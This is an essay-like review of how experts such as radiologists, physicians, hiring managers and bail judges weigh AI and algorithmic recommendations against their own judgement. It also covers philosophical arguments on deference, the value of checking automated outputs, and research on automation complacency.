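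The agreement rates can't show whether radiologists gave the AI too little weight. If 16% of the AI's flags were wrong and the radiologists rejected exactly those, they used it perfectly. If all of its flags were right, every rejection was a mistake. The study also didn't record what radiologists would have concluded without the AI. They had usually opened a scan before the AI's alert arrived, so they may often have agreed with the AI without deferring to it.

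Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and about 12% by the second. If around 12% of the flags were false all along, radiologists trusted the AI too little at first and learned to trust it the right amount. If 30% were false, they began well and then stopped catching its errors. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention learning, automation bias, and pressure to agree with the AI to avoid legal liability as possible explanations, but they cannot tell from their data which is right.

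They also measured how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's alerts to look at the image behind them. Radiologists who did this for about 8% of alerts agreed with 81% of the AI's flags, as did those who did it for about 45%. Those in between, at about 26%, agreed with 91%. The researchers suggest that the radiologists who looked least often bypassed the AI, while those who looked most often examined its evidence and found reasons to reject it. If they are right, two radiologists can have the same agreement rate even though only one is neglecting the AI.

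Follow-up scans are weak evidence of whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Among patients who had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist rejecting the AI's flag, 65% then had a negative result from both the radiologist and the AI, and 31% had a positive result from both. But only 3.8% of all patients had a second scan in that time, and doctors presumably ordered them for patients who worried them. A clot can also form or dissolve between scans. If a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged and a later scan showed nothing, the diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot.

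### Doctors who consult language models

Doctors can also do worse than a language model they are free to consult. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. All of them could use conventional references, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

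Automation neglect may not fully explain this result, because some physicians may never have seen the answers that produced GPT-4's high score, and so could not have given them too little weight. The physicians wrote their own questions to GPT-4, while the researchers used carefully prepared instructions when they tested it alone.

Two trials from 2025 had better results. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues gave 92 physicians cases on managing patient care. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about as high as GPT-4 alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues showed clinicians the AI's own assessment of each case and how it compared with theirs. The 70 clinicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when they gave theirs first, and 75% with conventional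 resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the assisted groups' scores.

The poor 2024 result therefore doesn't show that doctors generally ignore language models. The later trials suggest that doctors benefit when the task suits the model or when they reliably see its opinion. But a total score can't show how much weight a doctor gave the model's advice. Measuring that would require recording her probability estimates before and after she saw the advice, as Agarwal and colleagues did. The language model trials also used versions of GPT-4, and doctors can now consult much more capable models.

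### Four defences of the experts

Radiologists may have information that an accurate AI lacks, which is a reason to give weight to their own readings. The trial gives this some support, since clinical history made radiologists more accurate and the AI had no access to it. Agarwal and colleagues' estimates already allow for such private information, because they compare a radiologist's final probability with the best one she could have reached from the AI's output and her own earlier reading. Their method does assume that her reported probabilities capture everything in her reading that overlaps with the AI's. In a hospital, researchers could test whether private information explains overrides by recording what each radiologist knew when she overrode the AI. If it does, her overrides should be right more often when she had relevant information that the AI lacked.

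A radiologist might also worry about lawsuits, since dismissing a finding that the AI flagged could be hard to defend in court if the patient turns out to be ill. Agarwal and colleagues tested an extreme version of this idea, in which radiologists report whichever is higher, their own probability or the AI's. It fits the data worse than their preferred model, and it can't explain why radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. This rules out a refusal to revise downward, but not a milder reluctance. Nobody could sue over the patients in the trial, though habits from ordinary practice might have carried over. Researchers could test the effect of liability directly by comparing radiologists' overrides before and after a change in the law, or by randomly assigning legal responsibility in a simulated clinic.

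A radiologist can also be justified in overriding an AI that is probably right if one kind of error is more harmful than the other. But the difference in harm should affect what she recommends, not how probable she thinks the disease is. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight when estimating probabilities, so this defence doesn't apply to their finding unless the radiologists let harm influence their estimates. It could apply to the hospital data, which contain diagnoses but no probabilities. To check, the hospital could ask radiologists for a probability along with each diagnosis. Overrides made to avoid the more harmful error should mostly risk the less harmful one, while general distrust of the AI would produce overrides in both directions.

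The last defence is that the radiologist doesn't know how accurate the AI is on her own patients, and published averages can be a poor guide. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a review in which AI systems detected 88% of pulmonary embolisms and correctly cleared 86% of scans without one. If 10% of scans showed clots, such a system would flag about 21% of all scans, and fewer than half of its flags would be right. The hospital's AI flagged only half that many. A radiologist who relied on the review's figures would have trusted the hospital AI's flags far too little, without making any error in reasoning.

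Before the trial, the radiologists read about the AI's performance on various conditions and saw its output for 50 example patients, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought it inaccurate. A critic might therefore argue that they knew enough to give it more weight. But they got no feedback on individual cases, so they couldn't learn when the AI tended to be right and they tended to be wrong. Researchers could give radiologists a record of past cases, including how often the AI was right when it disagreed with them, and then estimate again how much weight they give it. If they came to rely on the AI more, and in the right cases, their earlier neglect was mostly due to a lack of information, but it would be much harder to excuse if nothing changed.

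Distrust of machines may not be the cause. Kovach and colleagues cite a large body of research in which people also give too little weight to advice from other people. They also reanalysed an experiment that labelled the same advice as either human or AI, and found that people revised their beliefs similarly under both labels.

### Separating the roles

If experts misuse an AI's output, hospitals could stop asking them to combine it with their own judgement. Pranav Rajpurkar, a researcher on the trial with 227 radiologists, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue for this in *Beyond Assistance* (Radiology, 2025). They describe three ways to separate the work. The AI could prepare the clinical background before a radiologist interprets the image, or a radiologist could interpret the image first and the AI could then draft the report. Hospitals could also assign some cases to the AI alone and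 others to radiologists.

Dividing cases between the AI and radiologists fits the trial's results best, but the calculations behind those results cover one finding at a time, and a real X-ray can show many. If the AI's reading is high-confidence for clear lungs but low-confidence for the heart, a radiologist has to open the image anyway, and she may notice something in the lungs. The hospital then saves little of her time and has to decide whether she can overrule the AI on a finding it was supposed to handle alone.

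It may also be hard to hide the AI's opinion from radiologists. A radiologist who knows that the AI handles the easy cases can infer that it was unsure about every case she receives. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that dividing cases this way might change what radiologists expect, and that radiologists might respond strategically. The radiologists in their trial had no reason to draw this inference, so radiologists working unaided under such a division might perform better or worse than the trial's estimates.

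Regulation is another obstacle, since most AI tools that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for radiology support a doctor's decision instead of replacing it. A hospital that permanently divides the work also gives up the gains that better-trained radiologists could achieve with the AI's help. Agarwal and colleagues recommend dividing the work only if the errors cannot be corrected, and their trial did not test whether training or feedback would correct them.

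## Following a rule of deference or judging each case

A hospital that lets the AI alone read some scans has adopted a deference rule, a policy of accepting the AI's output in a class of cases without judging each one. A radiologist can adopt the same rule for herself. It may give her the best expected result, but it can seem an odd choice, because she knows that some of the answers she accepts will be wrong and that she would have caught a few of them by looking carefully.

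### Why a careful look can make things worse

The AI gets 900 of her 1,000 scans right, and she disagrees with it on 220 of the 1,000. Suppose she looks again at those 220 and overrides the AI whenever the second look convinces her that it is wrong. She overrides it 50 times and is right in 20 of those cases. She ends up with 890 right answers (900 + 20 − 30), ten fewer than if she had accepted all of the AI's answers.

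A careful look would catch the AI's error on each of those 20 scans. But her careful looks also produce 30 new errors, and at the time she is just as sure of those judgments. She can make a habit of looking again or not, but she can't limit the habit to the 20 scans where it helps.

If there are two possible answers and both kinds of error are equally bad, judging case by case beats the rule only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases she overrides. With more than two answers, she and the AI can both be wrong, so she only needs to be right more often than the AI in those cases. Her accuracy on the other scans doesn't matter. Someone who is right 60% of the time can improve on a 99% accurate AI by overriding it twice and being right both times. The fraction she needs changes if one kind of error is worse than the other. If a missed tumour is ten times as bad as a false alarm, overriding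 an all-clear is worthwhile as long as she is right in more than one in eleven of those cases.

A clinician may find it hard to learn what fraction of her overrides are right. If she has overridden the AI 50 times and was right 30 times, her record could be luck, because someone who settled 50 disagreements by tossing a coin would do at least as well about one time in ten. She also needs someone to tell her which overrides were right, and in much of medicine nobody does.

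### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known argument for departing from a rule. In *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957), he imagined a sociologist with a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. No sensible sociologist would stick with the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in the data used to build it.

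Under the likelihood-ratio rule, evidence overturns a 90% prediction that the professor will go out only if it is more than nine times as likely when he stays at home as when he goes out. A broken leg easily meets that standard, but a report that he looked tired at lunch doesn't. The broken leg is also easy for someone else to confirm, and it isn't already included in the formula's prediction. A radiologist has similar evidence if the patient's notes record a metal implant exactly where the AI flagged a mass. A shadow that worries her is weaker evidence, because the AI analysed the same image and may have taken the shadow into account.

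Meehl did not think the broken-leg example justified much discretion. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), he and the psychologists Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued that real exceptions occur, but that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula see far more of them than there are, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones.

Much of the support for this reply comes from studies that compare experts with formulas. Grove and Meehl describe an early one from 1943, in which counsellors predicted new students' college grades. A simple equation used each student's test score and high-school record. The counsellors had both of these, plus interviews and other material, and still did not beat the equation. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled such studies on health and behaviour. It found that formal methods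 of combining the data were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better than the clinicians in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in only 6% to 16%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found an advantage for statistical methods, though it described their accuracy as only "somewhat greater".

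The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude from this literature that experts making high-stakes judgements would often do better to ignore most of the evidence, and sometimes to decide every case by a formula that a bright eight-year-old could work out.

That goes further than the contests can support. They mostly compare a formula with a clinician working without it, so they show which does better over a whole set of cases. A clinician who does worse overall might still be right in the few cases where she would overrule the formula if she saw its prediction. To find out, researchers have to study people who received a recommendation and chose when to depart from it.

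### Managers who overrule a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Applicants answered an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. The data from after the test was introduced cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

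The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed, because the firms paid for weeks of training and the median worker left after 99 days. In the 2017 revision of the paper, workers hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer than those hired without it, after adjustment for differences between places and periods.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. They divided each manager's exceptions by the largest number possible with the same applicants and vacancies to get an exception rate, which averaged 22%. Managers with higher rates hired people who left sooner, even compared with colleagues at the same location. These managers did not seem to be trading long service for better work, since exceptions were not linked to higher productivity in the firms that recorded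 hourly output. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something that the test missed, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers.

The data record who was hired but not who received an offer. If several green applicants turn a job down and a manager then hires a yellow one, she appears to have overruled the test even though she followed it. The researchers try to limit this problem by comparing similar pools of applicants, but they did not assign discretion at random. They also compare managers who make many exceptions with managers who make few. The result is therefore evidence that managers who often overrule the test do so too often, but the first few exceptions may still be good ones.

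### Judges who overrule a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) evaluates each judge separately, using bail decisions from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm scores each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. The judge makes the decision, and by law may consider only those risks.

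Counting bad outcomes would be unfair to lenient judges, who release more people and so see more of them reoffend. Angelova and colleagues therefore held the release rate fixed. If a judge released 80% of her defendants, they compared the misconduct among those people with the misconduct that would have occurred if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. In this comparison, a judge who overrides the algorithm only because she is more lenient than its designers gets the same result as the algorithm. A judge does better or worse than the algorithm only if she ranks defendants differently.

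Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. The city assigns cases to judges roughly at random, so the researchers could use the defendants of more lenient judges to estimate what similar people would have done. The findings depend heavily on this estimate. When Angelova and colleagues instead assumed the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

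An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, after accounting for the random assignment. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of them made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, so a rule of always following it would do harm in their cases.

The better judges were similar to the others in years of experience, politics and demographics, though fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used facts that the algorithm lacks. In a survey about setting money bail, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges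 also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. That arrest was a false broken leg, because one person's arrest is very little evidence about the next person's risk.

A judge who has never seen her own record therefore has little reason to think she belongs to the 10%. Long experience doesn't give her more reason to think so, and neither does feeling sure, because the weaker judges presumably felt sure too.

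People can also follow or override a recommendation for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision, perhaps because a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice has less to fear if it goes wrong. A judge can thus follow a good rule without having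 a view on whether the algorithm is right.

### Finding the cases where judgement adds something

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) offers a method for identifying in advance the cases where overrides might help. It starts with pairs of patients whose X-rays are identical. An algorithm that sees only the X-rays must give both patients in a pair the same answer. If, over many such pairs, a doctor picks out the ill patient more often than she would by chance, she must know something that the X-rays don't contain.

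Identical X-rays hardly ever occur, so Alur and colleagues look for groups of cases that are alike as far as the available algorithms can tell. They call a group indistinguishable if, for every algorithm in some chosen class,

|covariance of the algorithm's prediction with the true outcome, within the group| ≤ α

where α is a small number. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. When it is near zero, a higher prediction from the algorithm no longer goes with a higher chance of disease, so within that group the algorithms have nothing more to offer. The next step is to check whether the doctor's judgement still varies with the outcome. If it does, one can predict the outcome from her judgement within the group, using a straight line fitted to past cases. For outcomes scored from 0 to 1, Alur and colleagues prove that

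error using the doctor's judgement + 4 × (covariance of her judgement with the outcome)² ≤ error of any algorithm in the class + 2α

where "error" is the mean squared error within the group. The more closely her judgement tracks the outcome, the larger the guaranteed gain. If her judgement is useless, the fitted line is flat and ignores her.

They applied the idea to eight algorithms that had done well in a public competition to read chest X-rays. The test set had 500 X-rays, with the majority vote of five radiologists as the ground truth. Three other radiologists were compared with the algorithms. In diagnosing atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well overall. But in the 148 cases (29.6%) where all eight algorithms reported the condition, the radiologists' answers correlated better with the ground truth than any algorithm's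 did.

This result is easy to overrate. An algorithm that gives the same answer in all 148 cases has a correlation of zero by definition, so a radiologist needs only a little skill to beat it on that measure. The published rates imply that about 106 of the 148 patients had the condition, so the algorithms were right 72% of the time. The same rates show what would have happened if each radiologist had overruled the algorithms whenever she disagreed.

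| | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 35 | 18 | 17 | +1 |
| Second radiologist | 49 | 20 | 29 | −9 |
| Third radiologist | 15 | 8 | 7 | +1 |

If both errors are equally bad, two of the three radiologists would have done almost no better by judging each case than by always accepting the algorithms' shared verdict, and the second would have done clearly worse. Their judgement was still informative. When the first radiologist saw no collapse, the chance of a collapsed lung fell from 72% to 49%, and when she agreed with the algorithms it rose to 79%. Her reading could therefore affect whether a doctor should give a risky treatment that is justified only above, say, 60%, but not whether to order a cheap follow-up that is worth doing at 40%.

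Alur and colleagues regard the result as a lower bound on what radiologists can add, because these three saw only the X-ray, the same evidence the algorithms had. A doctor who had examined the patient might find more good reasons to override the algorithm. But the ground truth was a vote of radiologists, which may favour human readers who share their colleagues' habits.

A second test used photographs of groups that had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle. An algorithm using features such as each group's size and diversity predicted success with 72.2% accuracy, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human participants. But among photographs that the algorithm scored alike, the humans' guesses still helped distinguish the groups that had succeeded. People can therefore be less accurate than an algorithm on average and still add useful information, provided that someone works out how much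 weight to give their guesses.

### Letting an authority's verdict replace one's own reasons

Some philosophers argue that someone who has a better judge's verdict should stop weighing her own reasons. Joseph Raz developed this idea for practical authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his account, a person has legitimate authority over you if you would do better at acting on the reasons that apply to you by following her directives than by weighing those reasons yourself. Her directive then pre-empts those reasons, meaning that it replaces them instead of being weighed alongside them. If you weighed it alongside them, you would depart from it whenever your own reasons seemed strong enough, and since she is the better judge, those departures would mostly be mistakes.

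Linda Zagzebski, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), extends the argument to belief. She holds that when an authority believes something, that fact should replace your other reasons for and against believing it. Under pre-emption, the radiologist who saw a worrying shadow would have to disregard it rather than weigh it against the AI's verdict.

The bail study shows a gap in the argument. Even if an authority is better than you overall, your departures from it may not mostly be mistakes. For most of the judges they were, but the best 10% were presumably right to keep weighing their own reasons. Raz allows for overriding an authority that has made a clear mistake, which he distinguishes from a great one. If someone adds up a long column of whole numbers that includes a single decimal fraction and gets a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong without doing the sum. But a total that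 is out by thousands may look normal until somebody adds the column up again. You can correct the first mistake without relying on the skill at which the authority is better than you.

The main objection is that a rational person takes all of her evidence into account. The 90% accurate AI cleared the scan, but the radiologist saw something on it that was four times as probable with a tumour as without one. Together, these put the odds at 9 to 4 that the scan was clear, so the chance of a tumour was 31%. She would put it at only 10% if the AI's verdict pre-empted what she saw. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, she should report a tumour whenever its probability is above 25%, so pre-emption leads her to the wrong decision.

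The defender of pre-emption has to reply that people can't be trusted to do this calculation well. This reply is credible, given how badly the radiologists in the trial with 227 participants combined an AI's output with their own readings. But it turns pre-emption into advice for people who weigh evidence poorly, which someone who weighs it well has no reason to take.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey raises another difficulty, which is that someone who sets aside all their own reasons has no way to notice when an authority says something outrageous. One answer is to distinguish reasons about the question from reasons about the authority. A shadow on a scan is evidence about the patient, so the AI's verdict replaces it. Blur caused by the patient's movement is evidence that the AI does badly on this sort of scan, so the radiologist may still use it to decide whether the AI has any authority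 here. But the distinction isn't always clear. An absurd verdict is evidence that the authority has gone wrong, and the radiologist can recognise it as absurd only by using what she knows about the question.

Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI can be an authority of this kind at all. An authority is usually thought to have beliefs and to intend to pass them on. Rico Hauswald, in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), argues that the concept can be revised to drop these requirements and include AI systems. Andreas Wolkenstein, in *Healthy Mistrust* (2024), accepts that opaque medical algorithms can be authorities but denies that their results should replace everything else a patient believes. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), deny that accuracy makes a system an expert, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that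 AI systems lack. They would apply the term "expert" only to a person and an AI working together, once the person has properly mastered the system.

Whether an AI understands its subject matters less to the decision to defer than it seems. Raz's condition depends on how well you do by following a source, and a tide table can meet it without understanding the sea. Understanding matters more in a possible broken-leg case, where you may know a relevant fact that the source did not take into account. A radiologist who notices an implant can ask a human specialist whether he allowed for it, and so learn whether she has found something new. If an AI produces only a probability, she has to find that out some other way.

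### Rules with exceptions

An organisation could start by giving discretion only to people whose overrides have proved good, and requiring everyone else to follow the AI. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy suits all judges, because most would decide better if they always followed the algorithm, while the best would decide worse. But they needed a large set of cases, assigned to judges almost at random, to identify the best. A hospital that granted discretion on the basis of 50 overrides per radiologist would mostly be rewarding luck.

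Another option is to limit the number of overrides. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms might cap the exceptions each manager can make, and they cite theoretical work by Alex Frankel on conditions under which a cap is the best policy. A manager allowed only three exceptions a month has an incentive to save them for applicants she knows something important about. But the number of real exceptions varies, so a cap that is sensible in most months will force some bad decisions in a month with many of them. People may also treat the cap as an allowance to use up.

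A third kind of rule permits overrides only for listed reasons. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the pretrial officers who prepare reports for judges may recommend departing from the algorithm only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They do so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. They can also note aggravating factors that the algorithm doesn't consider, and the most common by far is a perceived threat to the community. This is much vaguer than a broken leg, and an officer uneasy about a defendant could probably find one. Yet aggravating factors were particularly good predictors of misconduct, and the weaker judges gave them too little weight. A list can therefore rule out poor reasons and also draw attention to good ones that people would otherwise neglect.

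The broken leg example suggests that a fact belongs on such a list if the AI had no access to it, it makes a large difference to the probability, and a second person could confirm it without knowing what anyone hopes to conclude. An implant at the site would qualify, for example, but an impression that the image looks suspicious meets none of these conditions. An organisation can also list a type of case because the AI performs poorly on it. Overriding the AI on the blurred scans, for instance, raised the radiologist's total from 900 right answers to 916.

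That gain depends on who decides which scans are blurred. A radiologist who already thinks the AI has missed a tumour may count a slightly soft image as blurred, and she then regains the discretion the rule was meant to remove. A technician or software could instead label the blurred scans before she sees the AI's answer. The hospital could then check the overrides made for each listed reason, and drop any reason for which the AI was right more often than she was.

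## Whether leaving AI output unchecked is rational

Once a hospital has a rule of deferring to AI on some class of scans, a radiologist can accept the AI's answer without opening the image. This saves her time for other patients, but she gives up any chance of catching an error. Mosier and Skitka had this kind of habit in mind when they defined automation bias. Whether the habit is a mistake depends on how much good checking the images would do compared with what else she could do in that time.

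### Strategies that fit their environment

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that people can reason well while ignoring much of the information available to them. He calls a strategy *ecologically rational* if it does well in the environment where someone uses it, given their limited time, knowledge and attention. It doesn't have to follow the rules of logic and probability.

One of his best-known examples is a strategy called take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, you start with the most reliable clue, such as whether one of them is a capital, and stop as soon as a clue favours one city. *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1999) used 20 real data sets to compare this strategy with multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 clues on average and regression 7.7. Regression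 did slightly better on the data used for fitting (77% right against 75%), but take-the-best did better on new cases (71% against 68%). Regression had given weight to chance patterns, so ignoring clues improved accuracy as well as saving effort.

In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), Gigerenzer accuses researchers of seeing biases where there are none. For example, many people think a coin is more likely to land heads-heads-tails than heads-heads-heads. Textbooks call this an error, because three tosses are equally likely to produce either. But if you toss a coin four times, heads-heads-tails appears somewhere in 4 of the 16 possible sequences and heads-heads-heads in only 3. People who learned about coins by watching short series of tosses are right about what they have seen, and the researchers have judged them by the answer to a different question. A critic who calls a radiologist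 biased for leaving AI output unchecked, because opening every image would catch more errors, has also chosen a standard, one that ignores the time and effort checking takes.

Gigerenzer and Odette Wegwarth argue in a 2013 chapter that the rule "trust your doctor" works only where doctors understand the medical evidence, have no conflicts of interest and don't order treatment to protect themselves from lawsuits. Accepting an AI's output unchecked may likewise be sensible in some hospitals but not in others.

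Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who founded the research programme that Gigerenzer criticises, replied to him in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996). They had always said that heuristics usually work well but also produce systematic errors, and they argued that presenting problems in the ways Gigerenzer prefers reduces some of these errors without removing them. Keith Stanovich and Richard West added in 2000 that on many of the disputed problems, people who score higher on cognitive ability tests more often give the textbook answer, which would be odd if that answer were the wrong standard.

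Both sides can therefore agree that never opening the image might be a good habit overall and still fail in predictable cases. They would disagree about how much those failures matter, and a calculation can partly settle that disagreement.

### What a check is worth

Checking an output pays off only if the output is wrong and the check reveals it. It always costs something, and it can also lead someone to overturn an output that was right. So

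value of a check = (chance of an error × chance the check catches it × loss avoided) − cost of checking − (chance of no error × chance the check overturns a good output × loss caused)

Suppose that 1 output in 100 is wrong, a review catches half of the errors, and each error costs $2,000. The first part of the formula is 0.01 × 0.5 × $2,000, so a check is worth at most $10. If only 1 output in 1,000 is wrong, a check is worth at most $1. In the table, the reviewer also wrongly overturns 1 good output in 1,000, and each of those mistakes costs $2,000 too.

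| Outputs that are wrong | Gain from errors caught | Loss from good outputs overturned | Most that the reviewer's time should cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | $50.00 | $1.90 | $48.10 |
| 1 in 100 | $10.00 | $1.98 | $8.02 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1.00 | $2.00 | nothing (a free check loses $1.00) |

A reviewer who is paid $60 an hour could spend up to eight minutes checking each output from an AI system that errs once in 100 outputs before the review cost more than it saved. With one that errs once in 1,000, her checks would do more harm than good even if she worked for free, because her own mistakes, though rare, would outweigh the errors she caught.

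The loss from an error matters as much as its probability. Suppose a missed tumour costs the equivalent of $200,000 and a needless follow-up costs $2,000. Checking the output of a system that errs once in 1,000 cases is then worth $98 per case, before subtracting the cost of the radiologist's time. A high accuracy figure therefore can't justify leaving output unchecked unless the cost of the errors is also known.

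A user can also check only the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose 1 output in 100 is wrong, a check costs $8, and checking every output yields a net gain of $2 per output. Suppose also that half the errors occur in an easily recognised tenth of the cases, such as blurred scans. In that tenth, 1 output in 20 is wrong, so each check yields a net gain of $42. Checking only those cases gains $4.20 per output averaged over all outputs, more than twice as much as checking everything.

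To use the formula, a person has to know roughly how often the AI is wrong, and she can underestimate this if her checks have found no errors. If she catches half of all errors and has found none in 100 checks, the true error rate could still be nearly 6%, and a check would then be worth up to $59. Some checks are worth making just to learn the error rate, a benefit the formula doesn't include.

The chance of catching an error may also fall as errors become rarer. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, 73 people spent 40 minutes monitoring three automated search feeds, which together missed something once and raised one false alarm. Only 34% of participants caught the miss, while 67% caught the false alarm. At a catch rate of 34%, checking the system that errs once in 1,000 is worth at most 68 cents instead of $1. But the 34% partly reflects how closely participants chose to watch. Someone who stops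 watching closely because she rarely catches anything will catch even less, so a low catch rate is a good reason not to check only if it stays low when she tries.

### Missed failures and the optimal observer

Automation researchers call it "complacency" when people monitor a machine too little because it seems reliable. The classic evidence comes from an experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993. Participants in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges for malfunctions, and they were supposed to step in when it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. Participants caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied but only 33% when it was constant. When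 monitoring the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures.

The engineering psychologist Neville Moray thought that results like these could not show complacency. He and Toshiyuki Inagaki wrote in 2000, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, that calling behaviour complacent is to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the system's design may be at fault. An operator can look at only one display at a time, so even one who divides her attention optimally will sometimes be looking at the fuel gauge when the engine gauge shows a problem. For Moray, complacency means looking at a display less often than this optimal observer would. In a 2003 paper he called looking too often scepticism, and looking about as often as one should "eutactic" behaviour.

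Suppose each malfunction stays visible for ten seconds if missed. An operator who glances at the engine gauges every 30 seconds will catch about a third of them, and to catch 82% she would have to glance about every 12 seconds. Whether 30 seconds is too long depends on how much worse she would steer if she looked away more often and how much harm a missed malfunction does, neither of which the 33% detection rate measures.

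Varying reliability also gives people a good reason to look more often, since they have to keep finding out how well the machine is working. But this doesn't fully justify how little the participants with constant automation checked. Some of them had a system that was constantly poor, which was a good reason to watch it closely. The others might also have been able to catch more failures without doing worse at their other tasks, since people with the same tasks caught 82% when reliability varied. Moray's defence is weakened if those people steered and managed fuel just as well, but gains support if they caught the extra failures by neglecting those tasks.

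Applying Moray's test requires working out what the optimal observer would do. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) attempted this in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They modelled a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention. When they applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation had incurred a higher penalty than necessary, so they fell short of Moray's standard. But they became more efficient over time, and Bagheri and Jamieson argue that this doesn't fit complacency, which should make monitoring worse as the session goes on. Improvement is what we would expect if people were learning how to divide their attention.

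The model also implies that an operator should sample the displays in the same way however reliable the automation is. This is surprising, because a check is less valuable when errors are rarer. Both may be true if she has to catch every malfunction within a fixed time, since she then has to look about once in that time whether malfunctions are common or rare. If she can let some go because catching them isn't worth the interruption, she should look less often at a more reliable system.

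People don't seem to adjust their monitoring much when automation is more or less reliable. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants monitored three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Eye tracking showed that they divided their attention about equally among the three. If all errors are equally harmful and equally easy to catch, a look at the 70% display is worth six times as much as a look at the 95% display, because its output is wrong six times as often. Participants who knew which display was least reliable should therefore usually have watched it most. Instead, they gave the most reliable display more attention than its error rate warranted, which complacency about reliable machines would not predict. They also failed to notice the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false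 alarms, and did worse when their workload was high.

### Looking without seeing

Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, agree with Moray that attention is central, and conclude that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated one for attention. But they don't see complacency as merely a sensible response to being busy. They found both complacency and automation bias even in experts, and report that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

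One reply to Moray is to measure how people sample information against an explicit standard, instead of counting the failures they miss. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did this in 2008 with 24 participants who ran a simulated process control system. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and participants could open displays of the raw data to verify each diagnosis before acting on it. The standard was the set of displays needed to verify a diagnosis, and participants often opened too few of them. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses during training checked more.

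This is better evidence than a detection rate, but it still compares people with someone who opens every display needed to verify the diagnosis, rather than with Moray's optimal observer. An optimal observer would stop when another look was no longer worth the time, and so may leave some displays unopened if the aid is seldom wrong and other work is waiting. The result shows that people verified incompletely, but calling that complacent would also require knowing how much time the extra checks would have taken from their other work.

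A different finding is harder for Moray to explain. In 1997, Duley and colleagues placed the automated gauges on top of the display that participants were using to steer, and participants still missed failures. They can't have missed them because they were looking somewhere else. Counting glances is therefore not enough to measure monitoring, since someone could look at a display as often as the optimal observer and take in nothing.

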